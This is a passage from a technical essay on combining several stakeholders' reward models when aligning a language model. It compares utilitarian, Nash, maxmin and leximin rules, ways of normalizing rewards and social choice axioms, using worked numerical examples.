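Adding a constant bᵢ to stakeholder i's rewards moves their zero point, and multiplying the rewards by a positive number aᵢ changes their unit. Economists classify comparisons between people by which of these changes would not affect anything meaningful.

| What is comparable | Harmless changes | Example of a meaningful statement | Rule that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
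| Nothing | Any aᵢ and any bᵢ for each stakeholder | Stakeholder 1 prefers Y to an even mixture of X and Z | None of the three |
| Ratios to a zero point | Any aᵢ for each stakeholder, but no bᵢ | Stakeholder 2's gain triples | Nash |
| Units | The same a for everyone, any bᵢ for each | Stakeholder 1 loses more than stakeholder 2 gains | Utilitarian |
| Levels | The same a and the same b for everyone | Stakeholder 2 is worse off than stakeholder 1 | Maxmin |

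The Nash rule compares each stakeholder's gain only with that stakeholder's other possible gains, so it doesn't require comparisons between stakeholders. Fan and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because developers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. The utilitarian rule requires all rewards to be in the same unit, but they don't need the same zero point, because adding a constant to one stakeholder's rewards raises every policy's total by the same amount.

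Of the three rules, maxmin requires the most information about how stakeholders' rewards compare. If a policy's value depended only on one fixed response, it would be enough to know who is worse off than whom. But stakeholder values are averages over many responses, and averages are meaningful only on a scale with a definite unit. On such scales, matching two stakeholders' reward levels at two points also fixes how their units compare. If stakeholder 1 is as well off at 3 as stakeholder 2 is at 1, and as well off at 6 as stakeholder 2 is at 2, one of stakeholder 2's points must be worth three of stakeholder 1's. A developer who can apply maxmin to averages therefore has all the information needed for the utilitarian rule, but the information needed for the utilitarian rule is not enough for maxmin. Most other members of the power-mean family require a common unit and a meaningful zero point.

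### Changing one stakeholder's scale

The table below shows the running example with only stakeholder 2's rewards changed. They are ten times as large in one column and 9 points higher in the other.

| | Original values | Stakeholder 2 times 10 | Stakeholder 2 plus 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 1 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| Y | 6, 3 | 6, 30 | 6, 12 |
| Z | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 35 | 3.5, 12.5 |
| Utilitarian choice | X | Z | X |
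| Nash choice | Y | Y | X |
| Maxmin choice | Z | X | X |

Multiplying stakeholder 2's rewards by 10 swaps the choices of the utilitarian and maxmin rules. In the move from X to Z, stakeholder 1 loses 5.5 points and stakeholder 2 now gains 25, so the utilitarian rule selects Z. Stakeholder 1 is now the worse-off party under every response, so maxmin selects X, stakeholder 1's favorite. The Nash rule still selects Y because all three products grow tenfold.

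Adding 9 to stakeholder 2's rewards does not change the utilitarian choice, but it changes the maximin and Nash choices to X. The Nash choice returns to Y if the disagreement point also moves from (0, 0) to (0, 9), because the gains are then the same as before. The developer could not detect the extra 9 points from stakeholder 2's comparisons. The tenfold change would also leave all of stakeholder 2's predicted choices the same if stakeholder 2's judgments were ten times noisier than the developer had assumed.

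The utilitarian rule picks X when the multiplier on stakeholder 2's rewards is below 1.5, Y between 1.5 and 5, and Z above 5. Maxmin moves in the opposite direction as the multiplier rises and, among unmixed responses, picks Y between about 1.2 and 6. All three rules therefore pick Y for multipliers from 1.5 to 5 if responses can't be mixed. At exactly 2, where Y is worth 6 to each stakeholder, they pick Y even if the policy can mix responses. The conflict between the rules in the running example, which seemed to be about fairness, thus disappears if one of stakeholder 2's points is worth two of stakeholder 1's.

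The Nash rule's result doesn't depend on the units of each stakeholder's rewards, so it can't reflect that one stakeholder has more at stake than another. Suppose stakeholder 2's rewards should be ten times as large, because a bad response puts stakeholder 2 in danger but only annoys stakeholder 1. Most people would want a shared model to take that into account, but the Nash rule gives the same answer whether or not the rewards are scaled up.

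### Ways of setting a common scale

Normalization sets a zero point and a unit for each stakeholder's rewards, using the same procedure for every stakeholder. The next table applies six such procedures to the running example. Averages and the reference policy give every listed response equal probability, and only single responses can be chosen, not random mixtures of them. The last column adds a fourth response, W, worth −91 to stakeholder 1 and 1 to stakeholder 2. Nobody would choose W, because stakeholder 1 detests it and stakeholder 2 likes it no better than X.

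| Procedure | Utilitarian choice | Maxmin choice | Choices after adding W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: worst response at 0, best at 1 | Y | Y | Z, Z |
| Equal variance: average at 0, standard deviation of 1 | Y | Y | Z, Y |
| Reference policy at 0, unit unchanged | X | Y | X, Z |
| Fraction of one's own best reward | Y | Y | Y, Y |
| Win rate against the reference policy | Y | Y | Y, Y |
| Log-sigmoid transform, with Y as the reference | Y | Y | Y, Y |

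Range normalization makes X, Y and Z worth 1, 0.45 and 0 to stakeholder 1, and 0, 0.8 and 1 to stakeholder 2. Y has the highest total, minimum and product. Adding a fourth response, W, stretches stakeholder 1's range from 5.5 points to 100, so X, Y and Z become worth 1, 0.97 and 0.945 to stakeholder 1. Because stakeholder 1 now appears nearly satisfied with all three, stakeholder 2's preferences decide the outcome, and the utilitarian and maximin rules both switch to Z. The Nash rule also switches to Z if the disagreement point is each stakeholder's worst response, but it stays at Y if the disagreement point remains at the original (0, 0).

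Scaling rewards to equal variance is also sensitive to W when all four responses have equal weight. But a developer can weight responses by how often the reference policy gives them. If W comes up once in a thousand responses and X, Y and Z share the rest equally, one of stakeholder 2's points counts as about 3.5 of stakeholder 1's, and the utilitarian choice is still Y. If W comes up once in a hundred responses, the ratio is about 9 and the utilitarian choice becomes Z.

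Measuring each stakeholder's reward from its average under a reference policy removes the arbitrary constant in that reward. Xiong and Singh do this in their theory by assuming that every reward has the same average under a known base policy. Under the maxmin rule, the best policy is then the one with the largest minimum gain over that baseline. The units still depend on the fitted reward models, so this doesn't help the utilitarian rule, for which differences in zero points were already irrelevant.

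Dividing by each stakeholder's own best reward protects against W, but not against a response that one stakeholder values extremely highly. Suppose the list gains a response worth 90 to stakeholder 1 and −100 to stakeholder 2. No rule here would pick it, but it cuts stakeholder 1's fractions for X, Y and Z to 0.1, 0.07 and 0.04. The utilitarian choice moves to Z, because stakeholder 1's preferences among these three responses now barely affect the total. The maxmin choice moves to X, because stakeholder 1 now appears worst off under all three. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids most of this effect because it calculates each stakeholder's best value using only policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point. With that restriction, the new response raises stakeholder 1's best value only from 9 to 9.8.

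A win rate is the chance that a stakeholder prefers a given response to one drawn from the reference policy. It doesn't depend on the constant in the reward model, and a single terrible response can't move it far, since beating that response by 100 points counts for no more than beating it by 10. For the same reason, the win rate captures little of the difference between a mild preference and an intense one. If stakeholders supply equal amounts of data and the developer samples pairs from the reference policy, adding up win rates ranks responses by the Borda count, as pooled RLHF does.

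### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues suggest replacing each reward with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a chosen reference response to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that y would win a comparison with y_ref. The subtraction matters because any curved transformation of the raw reward would depend on the arbitrary constant for that prompt.

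The transform shrinks differences between rewards that are already high. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, a difference most people would barely notice. At a KL penalty of 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01.

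The sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of a product of probabilities. If the judgments are independent, that product is the chance that the response beats the reference in all of them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues designed the method to combine objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In their example, one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both objectives, while another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. The raw rewards have the same total, but the transformed rewards favor the balanced response, whose product of probabilities is 1.8 times as large.

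With stakeholders in place of objectives, the method resembles the Nash rule applied to each response separately. If Y is the reference in the running example, the chance that both stakeholders would choose a response over Y is 11 percent for X, 25 percent for Y (a tie counts as a coin toss for each) and 5 percent for Z, so the method picks Y. The result depends on the reference. For helpfulness, the paper's default is the 85th percentile of the rewards of sampled responses, which in the running example would be each stakeholder's own favorite, and the method would then pick X. The transform is nearly linear far below the reference, so with demanding references the sum is close to an ordinary total. The transform also doesn't change the unit of each stakeholder's reward, so a noisy stakeholder still has less influence than a consistent one with the same concerns.

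### The case for the 0-to-1 scale

Relative utilitarianism, which adds up range-normalized rewards, has been derived from axioms in several ways. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) starts from the conditions that Kenneth Arrow showed cannot all be satisfied together. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken it, chiefly by letting society consider how intense people's preferences are. Relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies the weakened condition together with the others, adapted to lotteries.

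One can also use their reasoning to defend what happened when W joined the list. An observer can say that one person prefers Y to Z more strongly than another prefers Z to Y only by comparing both preferences with other alternatives. On this view, W is evidence that stakeholder 1's preference for Y over Z is weak compared with how strongly stakeholder 1 can feel about a response. But the defense works only if the list of alternatives is reasonably complete for everyone. If the developer happens to include the response one stakeholder would find worst and leaves out the other's, the comparison is skewed.

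*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* makes the commitment behind the 0-to-1 scale easier to judge by considering a planner who can raise one person's probability of getting their favorite option instead of their least favorite by lowering that probability for someone else. From Harsanyi's premises and three axioms about the planner's exchange rates, it derives relative utilitarianism, under which a percentage point of this probability always counts the same for everyone. In the running example, stakeholder 1's gain of 5.5 points from getting X instead of Z has to count the same as stakeholder 2's gain of 2.5 points from getting Z instead of X.

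Scaling each stakeholder's rewards so that their worst response scores 0 and their best scores 1 is attractive when nothing is known about the stakeholders. It is much less attractive if one person's worst response is a stiff tone and another's is wrong advice about a drug dose. Sen objected in 1970, on more technical grounds, that other procedures treat people just as symmetrically, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all their options add up to 1.

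### Equal say and equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, examines how to choose between such normalization procedures. It mainly considers a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to put the theories on one scale, but the same formal problem arises in comparisons between people. The paper evaluates the procedures by the principle of equal say, which holds that parties with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

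Some proposals for putting stakeholders' rewards on a common scale fail on simple cases. Suppose one person finds nearly every response fine and hates a few, while a second has the reverse preferences, finding nearly every response poor and a few wonderful. Because of this symmetry, they should presumably have equal influence. Equalizing the distance from the average to the best response across people gives the first person far more influence, because their average is already close to their best. Sen's alternative, which amounts to equalizing the distance from the worst response to the average, favors the second person instead.

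Range normalization treats the mirror images alike but doesn't adjust for stakeholders who rate every response as either good or bad. Suppose one stakeholder scores five of ten responses at 1 and the other five at 0. Another scores one response at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but the first has a strong preference between most pairs of responses and the second between few. Normalizing to equal variance corrects for this by multiplying the second stakeholder's rewards by about 2.2 relative to the first's.

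The paper also has a geometric argument. A stakeholder's rewards for n responses are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A stakeholder who scores all responses equally has no influence on the choice, and the points for such stakeholders form a straight line. A stakeholder's influence is then the distance from their point to that line. With ordinary distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, so giving stakeholders equal influence means giving their rewards equal variance. The distance is √15.17, or about 3.9, for stakeholder 1 and √3.5, or about 1.9, for stakeholder 2. One unit of stakeholder 2's reward should therefore count as much as about 2.1 units of stakeholder 1's.

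But the argument depends on how one measures distance. If the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal say leads to the 0-to-1 scale instead. If distance is the sum of the differences, equal say leads to equalizing the average distance from the median response. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that ordinary distance is "not obviously correct" here, and they add a second argument based on voting power. Before anyone knows what the others want, a small increase in any party's weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as judged by that party. This also leads to equal variance. Counting only the chance of changing the decision leads instead to equalizing the average gap between two options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively recommend equal variance, the only candidate that both arguments support.

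*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a related write-up that came out of work with the same three philosophers, is less confident. It describes the search as having failed in a certain sense, because no normalization was clearly the best. Any normalization with Pareto efficient results must also either make one party a dictator or violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the trouble with W is not specific to the 0-to-1 scale. The procedure that treats mirror images differently uses the distance from average to best, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* gives an appealing interpretation of that distance. It is how much someone who knew nothing of their own preferences would gain by learning them, since otherwise they could only choose at random.

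For the original three responses, these procedures count one of stakeholder 2's points as between 1.8 and 2.8 of stakeholder 1's. The utilitarian choice is Y anywhere in that range, so the choice of procedure makes little difference. Adding W raises the ratio to 40 under the 0-to-1 scale and 37 under equal variance, but leaves it at 2.6 when each stakeholder's own best reward sets the unit. Removing absurd responses from the list therefore removes much of the disagreement between the methods, though someone has to decide which responses are absurd.

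### One prompt at a time or all prompts together

A developer can normalize rewards separately for each prompt or once across all prompts. Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors call the two approaches narrow and broad, and they favor the broad one.

The Pell Grant example, in which most users lose a little and a minority gains a lot, shows why. With two possible answers, narrow normalization sets the gap between them to 1 for every user, so adding up rewards becomes a majority vote that ignores how much each user gains or loses. If each user's rewards span 40 points across all prompts, broad normalization to a 0-to-1 scale turns a high-income user's loss of 1 point into 0.025 and a low-income user's gain of 20 points into 0.5. The average gain is 0.08, so the utilitarian rule keeps the mention of the grant. Broad normalization equalizes only people's overall influence, so a given prompt can still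 matter more to some people than to others.

Narrow normalization can also produce circular choices. If one stakeholder ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a policy that has only two of the responses available at a time will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two votes to one.

The broad approach is harder to carry out because it requires estimating how often each prompt and response will come up, and developers with different expectations will set different scales. For a language model, past prompts and the reference policy give a workable estimate, but using them makes a stakeholder's influence depend on what other users tend to ask.

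### What a common scale is for

Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors distinguish three purposes a normalization might serve. It might be a claim about how people's welfare really compares. It might be a fairness measure that deliberately ignores real differences, so that someone with extremely strong preferences can't dominate everyone else. Or it might be a way to reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about how people compare. The authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first purpose.

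A developer who normalizes rewards has to make an ethical choice between these purposes. If the aim is to maximize total welfare, giving everyone's rewards the same spread is a mistake whenever some people have more at stake. The mistake can be worse for maxmin, which is meant to help the worst-off, because setting everyone's average to 0 hides that one stakeholder is badly off under every available response. If the aim is equal influence, both results are acceptable, but the totals and minimums no longer measure welfare, so Harsanyi's argument for using totals and Rawls's for using minimums are much weaker.

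Using raw Bradley–Terry scores without rescaling them still puts stakeholders on a common scale. On that scale, people who answer more consistently and groups whose members agree more get more weight in the total. Few people would defend this scale if someone proposed it openly. People compare friends, patients or children every day, which suggests that a better scale is possible in principle.

### Evidence for real differences

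The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents the strength of preferences, the 0-to-1 rule is the only possible basis for comparing people. Coakley (2015) takes a different view, calling such comparisons "epistemic not impossible" in the subtitle of *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, evidence could reduce it.

Harsanyi's impartial observer has to rank one person's situation against another's, using what economists call extended preferences. Harsanyi assumed that all such observers would have the same extended preferences, and *Fair Utilitarianism* reports that this assumption has drawn much criticism. A developer could still check how far a panel agrees by asking its members how bad a wrong dosage is for a patient compared with a cold tone for a casual user.

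Noise in stakeholders' answers is easier to measure. A developer could include test questions that have an obviously better answer and plausibly matter equally to everyone. If one stakeholder picks the worse answer 2 percent of the time and another 15 percent, the fitted reward gaps between the better and worse answers are 3.9 and 1.7 points, so multiplying the second stakeholder's rewards by about 2.2 makes the gaps equal. This corrects for carelessness only to the extent that both stakeholders care equally about the test questions, and only if each is about as noisy on the questions that matter as on the test questions.

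Observable consequences can help in comparing stakeholders' reward levels. Maxmin needs these levels, and no set of comparisons between responses can supply them. A developer whose model gives medical or legal advice could record who received a late diagnosis or lost a benefit, following Rawls in looking at people's circumstances instead of their satisfaction. Willingness to pay is a worse measure, because a rich user will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

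Imprecise evidence can still identify the best policy or rule some out. In the running example, a developer who is confident only that one of stakeholder 2's points is worth between 1.5 and 5 of stakeholder 1's can conclude that Y is the utilitarian choice. If the plausible range is 1 to 3, X or Y could be best, but Z could not. A sensible procedure is to compute the range of exchange rates over which each policy is best, then check whether the evidence about the stakeholders allows rates outside it. For maxmin, the developer would have to check the plausible levels as well as the exchange rates.

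## Which social choice properties each rule has

Which rules a developer can use also depends on how far they can compare stakeholders' rewards. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, grew out of a proof that almost no rule meets even modest requirements without such comparisons.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Arrow published the theorem in 1951. It applies to rules that rank three or more options for every possible set of individual preferences. In the version that d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give, the rule must meet three conditions:

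1. Strong Pareto: an option that is better for someone and worse for no one ranks higher, and options that are equally good for everyone tie.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two options depends only on people's values for those two.
3. Only order counts: changing one person's numbers without changing the order of that person's options makes no difference.

Only a dictatorship meets all three. One person's strict preferences then always decide the outcome, whatever anyone else wants.

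The running example shows why. The first two conditions together imply that only the responses' values matter, not their names. Stakeholder 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and stakeholder 2 has the opposite preferences. If only order counts, the conflict between X and Y is identical to the one between Y and Z, so the rule must treat them the same way. Favoring stakeholder 1 puts X first and favoring stakeholder 2 puts Z first, so Y, the compromise, can never win. Treating every such conflict as a tie also fails, because a fourth response worth (6, 4) would then tie with X, as Y does, and so would have to tie with Y, although it is better than Y for stakeholder 2 and no worse for stakeholder 1.

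The third condition discards all information about how strongly people feel. Sen showed that restoring this information is not enough if the strengths remain incomparable between people. Under independence, a ranking of X and Y can use only each stakeholder's rewards for X and Y. Changing the zero point and unit of stakeholder 1's rewards can turn 9 and 6 into 1 and 0, or into any other two numbers in the same order. For stakeholder 1, the step from X to Y is 1.2 times as large as the step from Y to Z on any scale, but independence rules out using this ratio because it depends on the reward for Z.

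Separate reward models provide this kind of information, since they contain strengths of preference but no common scale. Fitting rewards instead of collecting rankings therefore doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. A looser form of independence, which lets the ranking of any ten responses depend on people's values for all ten, doesn't avoid it either. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that this form is equivalent to the original condition whenever there are more than ten responses.

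A developer who doesn't want a dictator must therefore compare rewards across stakeholders or give up independence. The utilitarian and leximin rules compare rewards. Normalizing each stakeholder's rewards to a 0-to-1 scale gives up independence, because the best and worst responses affect the ranking of all the others. The Nash rule uses the disagreement point's values in every comparison.

### What each kind of comparison leads to

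If the developer can compare gains and losses across stakeholders but not levels, each stakeholder's zero point is arbitrary. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the utilitarian rule is then the only one that satisfies strong Pareto, independence and anonymity (exchanging people's positions makes no difference).

The proof is short for two stakeholders. If X is worth (9, 1) and Y is worth (6, 3), subtracting 6 from all of stakeholder 1's values and 1 from all of stakeholder 2's leaves (3, 0) and (0, 2). This doesn't change the ranking, because the zero points are arbitrary. By anonymity, (0, 2) is as good as (2, 0), and by strong Pareto, (3, 0) is better than (2, 0), so X is better than Y. By the same steps, the option with the higher total always ranks first.

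The theorem depends on the premise that utility levels are not comparable between people. A rule can't favor the worse-off without information about who they are, and d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that this premise builds in the utilitarian rule's indifference to how utility is distributed. The theorem is a good reason to add up rewards when a developer knows nothing about levels, but it is no reason to ignore who is worse off when the developer does know.

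Leximin, which is maxmin with tie-breaking, is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, independence, anonymity and an equity condition proposed by the economist Peter Hammond. The condition applies to choices that affect only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other under both options. It requires choosing the option that the worse-off person prefers.

This result depends almost entirely on the equity condition, which is stronger than it looks. Suppose three people have values of (1, 10, 10). Under the condition, (1.5, 3, 10) is better because the worst-off person gains and only the second person loses. For the same reason, (2, 3, 3) is better still. Anyone who accepts the condition for two people must therefore accept that one person's gain of 1 point can outweigh losses of 7 points each for two others, and more steps could add any number of losers.

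D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. They suppose that levels are comparable but gains are not, and that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking. When two people disagree, the rule can't consider how much each would gain or lose. If one is worse off under both options, the rule must either always side with that person or always side with the other. Always siding with the better-off leads to leximax, which maximizes the highest value first, and a very mild equity condition excludes it. The derivation depends on the premise that gains are not comparable, which is hard to accept for language models because their stakeholder values are averages and so need a scale with a definite unit.

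This left open which rules are possible when both gains and levels are comparable. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers answered that question in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978), and d'Aspremont and Gevers summarize the result in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002). Suppose there are three or more people, and rankings satisfy strong Pareto, ignore unaffected people, treat individuals with a minimal degree of symmetry, and don't change when everyone's values move to a new common zero point and unit. Then the rule must be leximin, leximax or weighted utilitarian. A weighted utilitarian rule may use another criterion to break ties between equal weighted totals. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and continuity rules out leximin and leximax.

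The choice is somewhat wider than this suggests, because two of the premises are open to dispute. The Nash rule is excluded because adding the same constant to everyone's values can change its ranking. But if zero represents something, such as the outcome without an agreement, adding a constant changes what the values mean, so the ranking need not stay the same. For this case, the survey also proves that strong Pareto, continuity and anonymity lead to the Nash rule when all gains are positive and each person's unit is arbitrary. The proof takes logarithms, which turn a change of unit into a change of zero point, so the argument for adding up values becomes an argument for adding up their logarithms.

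The other disputable premise is that people unaffected by a choice must not influence it. Without it, a rule can weight each value by its rank. In the running example, Y wins if the lower value has a weight of 2 and the higher a weight of 1. But under such rules, a person who gets the same value from both options can change which one wins. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from the lowest value to the highest, and two options give (2, 6) and (3, 4.2) to the two people they affect. If a third person gets 0 from both, the second option wins by 10.2 to 10. If that person gets 10 from both, the first wins by 28 to 27.4.

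### How the rules compare

The table adds maxmin and one more property, consistency under lotteries. This property requires that if one policy is better than another, mixing each with a third in the same proportions doesn't reverse the ranking.

| Property | Maxmin | Leximin | Utilitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if everyone gains |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for gains |
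| Continuity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if everyone gains |
| Ignores unaffected people | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if everyone gains |
| Consistent under lotteries | No | No | Yes | No |

Maxmin fails strong Pareto because it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 5) equally. It satisfies a weaker version, which requires an option that is better for everyone to rank higher. In training, once the lowest value can't rise any further, the maxmin objective doesn't push the policy to improve anyone else's.

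Maxmin's ranking can also depend on people who are unaffected by the choice. Two options worth (2, 6, 5) and (3, 4, 5) differ only for the first two people, and maxmin picks the second option. If the third person has 1 instead of 5 under both, the lowest value is 1 either way and maxmin ranks the options equally, although nothing has changed for the first two people. A single group that the model serves badly whatever it does can therefore stop maxmin from protecting anyone else. Leximin and the utilitarian rule avoid this problem, so a developer using either one can include unaffected people without changing the result.

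Leximin is not continuous. Given a choice between (1, 9) and (1 + e, 2), it picks the first when e is zero but switches to the second when e is a millionth of a point, which gives the better-off person 7 fewer points. Estimated rewards always contain errors of about a millionth of a point, so estimation error alone can change the choice. Maxmin also picks the second option whenever e is above zero, and it counts as continuous only because it is indifferent when e is exactly zero. Its continuity is therefore little reason to prefer it to leximin.

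The Nash rule is anonymous only if everyone has the same fallback. With a disagreement point of (5, 0), values of (8, 6) give gains of 3 and 6, whose product is 18, while values of (6, 8) give gains of 1 and 8, whose product is 8. Swapping the two people's fallbacks along with their values would leave the product unchanged, because the rule is symmetric in gains but not in final values.

Maxmin, leximin and Nash all fail the lottery condition. For example, each ranks (2, 3) above (1, 5), but if both are mixed equally with (5, 1), the results are (3.5, 2) and (3, 3), and all three rules rank the second mixture higher. The utilitarian totals are 5 and 6 before mixing and 5.5 and 6 after, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. Developers using the utilitarian rule can therefore improve the answers to one kind of prompt without considering the rest, but under the other rules the best answer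 to one prompt may depend on who benefits from the others. Defenders of those rules would reply that letting people take turns requires this dependence between prompts.

The utilitarian rule has every property in the table, and Harsanyi's theorem derives weighted sums from the lottery and Pareto conditions alone. But the table omits the property that critics of the rule care about most, a preference for transfers from better-off to worse-off people. For example, moving one point from the better-off to the worse-off person changes (6, 2) to (5, 3). Leximin, maxmin and Nash all rank (5, 3) higher, while the utilitarian rule ranks the two equally.

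### Who counts as a stakeholder

An anonymous rule treats all stakeholders alike, but a stakeholder may be one person or a million. If the developer splits stakeholder 2 into groups with identical preferences, each group adds to the weight of stakeholder 2's rewards in the total, so the utilitarian choice moves from X to Y with two groups and to Z with six. The Nash rule still chooses Y with two groups, but it chooses Z 30 percent of the time with three and always with five. If the developer splits stakeholder 1 in two instead, the Nash rule chooses X a third of the time.

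Maxmin picks Z in all these cases because copying a value can't change which value is lowest. In the weighted power-mean family that Xiong and Singh use, the stakeholders' weights drop out as the exponent approaches minus infinity. Copies affect leximin only when it breaks ties. It ranks (1, 5) and (5, 1) equally, but counting the first stakeholder twice turns them into (1, 1, 5) and (5, 5, 1), and leximin then ranks the second higher.

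Maxmin is vulnerable when groups are merged. Suppose three groups of equal size get rewards of (5, 9, 1) from one response and (4, 4, 4) from another. Maxmin picks the second. If the developer merges the last two groups and uses their average reward, the rewards become (5, 5) and (4, 4), so maxmin picks the first. The third group then drops from 4 points to 1, which the merged values don't show. The Nash rule also switches to the first response, even if the merged group gets double weight. A utilitarian total weighted by group size is 15 for the first response and 12 for the second however the developer draws the groups, provided that each group's reward is the true average of its members' rewards.

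The choice of groups therefore matters much more under maxmin than under a size-weighted total. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether rural users with poor eyesight are a separate stakeholder from other rural users. An algorithm that infers groups from comparisons does not avoid this decision, because it groups people by how they choose between responses, which may not match how badly the model serves them.

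Counting groups equally may also be unfair. Suppose one response is worth 10 points to 990 of 1,000 users and 2 points to the other 10, while a second response is worth 3 points to everyone. Maxmin picks the second, so 990 users lose 7 points each in order for 10 users to gain 1 point each.

Defenders can say that a group's share of users doesn't measure how important its preferences are. People who rely on screen readers have the same claim to a usable answer whether they are 1 percent of users or 20 percent. Defenders can also compare people one at a time. Each member of the minority gets less under the first response than anyone in the majority gets under the second, so nobody in the majority has as strong a complaint.

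Counting each group once, regardless of size, gives minority members extra influence under the utilitarian rule but not under maxmin. Adding up one score per group counts each minority member's reward 99 times as heavily as a majority member's, so a utilitarian should weight groups by size. Maxmin would still choose the second response if every user were a separate stakeholder and the members of each group had the same rewards, and it would then be treating all 1,000 people alike. Critics who say that maxmin gives minority members too much influence are really objecting that it ignores how many people lose and how much, which was Harsanyi's complaint.

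### When the reward model can't represent agreement

These results assume that the stakeholders' rewards are known and that any ranking of responses is possible. Real reward models can produce only some rankings. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features, as the last layer of a typical reward model does. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example of the limitation. If three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it can never put the middle one first.

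Ge and colleagues prove that fitting one such model to everyone's comparisons can violate unanimity, meaning that the model may score response A below response B even though everyone prefers A. This holds for the Bradley–Terry method and a broad class of similar methods, even if every person ranks every response.

Their counterexample has responses a, b and c with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose 60 percent of people weight the features (1, 3), ranking the responses a, b, c, while the other 40 percent weight them (−1, 0) and rank them in reverse. (The published proof gives the majority different weights, which don't produce the required ranking; Nasipuri and colleagues note that this is easy to correct.) The Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about (0.27, 0), so the second feature has essentially no effect on its scores. Now add a response c′ whose first feature is lower than c's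 by a small amount e and whose second is higher by e/2. Everyone prefers c′ to c, since the majority gains 0.5e and the minority gains e, but the fitted model scores c′ lower by about 0.27e. The full proof also adds near-copies of a and b, and the fitted weights barely change if all the copies are close enough to the originals.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the limit that disagreement places on the size of the model's weights. When people disagree, large weights increase the loss because they make the model confidently wrong about someone. Within this limit, comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on the weights, while c and c′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for more flexible models,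 specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two.

Better data can make a fitted weighted sum respect unanimity, at least in an idealized case. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, it does so, including on pairs that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart.

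Separate reward models avoid the problem more directly. If every stakeholder's own model is accurate and scores c′ above c, any positively weighted sum of the scores does too. In the example, weighting the two groups by size gives feature weights of (0.2, 1.8), which favor c′ by 0.7e. The result holds whatever scale each stakeholder's rewards are on, so the developer doesn't need to solve the comparison problem first. Unanimity is common among a handful of stakeholders, or among the few written principles that Hollender and Kraiczy treat as voters, though it is rare among thousands of people.

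Ge and colleagues also test for majority consistency, which requires a rule to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if a weighted sum of features can produce that ranking. Standard reward learning fails this test too. Using only the majority's preference in each pair restores majority consistency, but every rule that uses only this information violates unanimity.

Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, starts from the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring response that some weighted sum of features could put in that position without contradicting a unanimous preference. "Leximax" here does not mean favoring the best-off. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, always puts a majority's shared favorite first,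 and never demotes the winner because someone ranks it higher. Computing the ranking requires solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses.

The rule assumes that a weighted sum of the features can represent each person's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by letting each response's score deviate from the weighted sum while keeping the total deviation small. A new response has no such deviation, so in practice only the weighted sum can be used to score it. On a dataset that recorded who made each judgment, their weighted sum contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16 percent less often than the Bradley–Terry one did.

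Majority consistency is a strange goal for anyone who wants to maximize total reward or protect the worst-off. In the Pell Grant example, it requires leaving out information that a fifth of users badly need. Unanimity is a reasonable test for all the rules here, but majority consistency favors the view that strength of preference shouldn't count.

### Voting over policies

Some developers may prefer not to compare rewards between stakeholders at all. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures how good a policy is for a stakeholder by the share of all possible policies that the stakeholder likes less. Rescaling or shifting someone's rewards doesn't change that share, so the method doesn't need a common scale.

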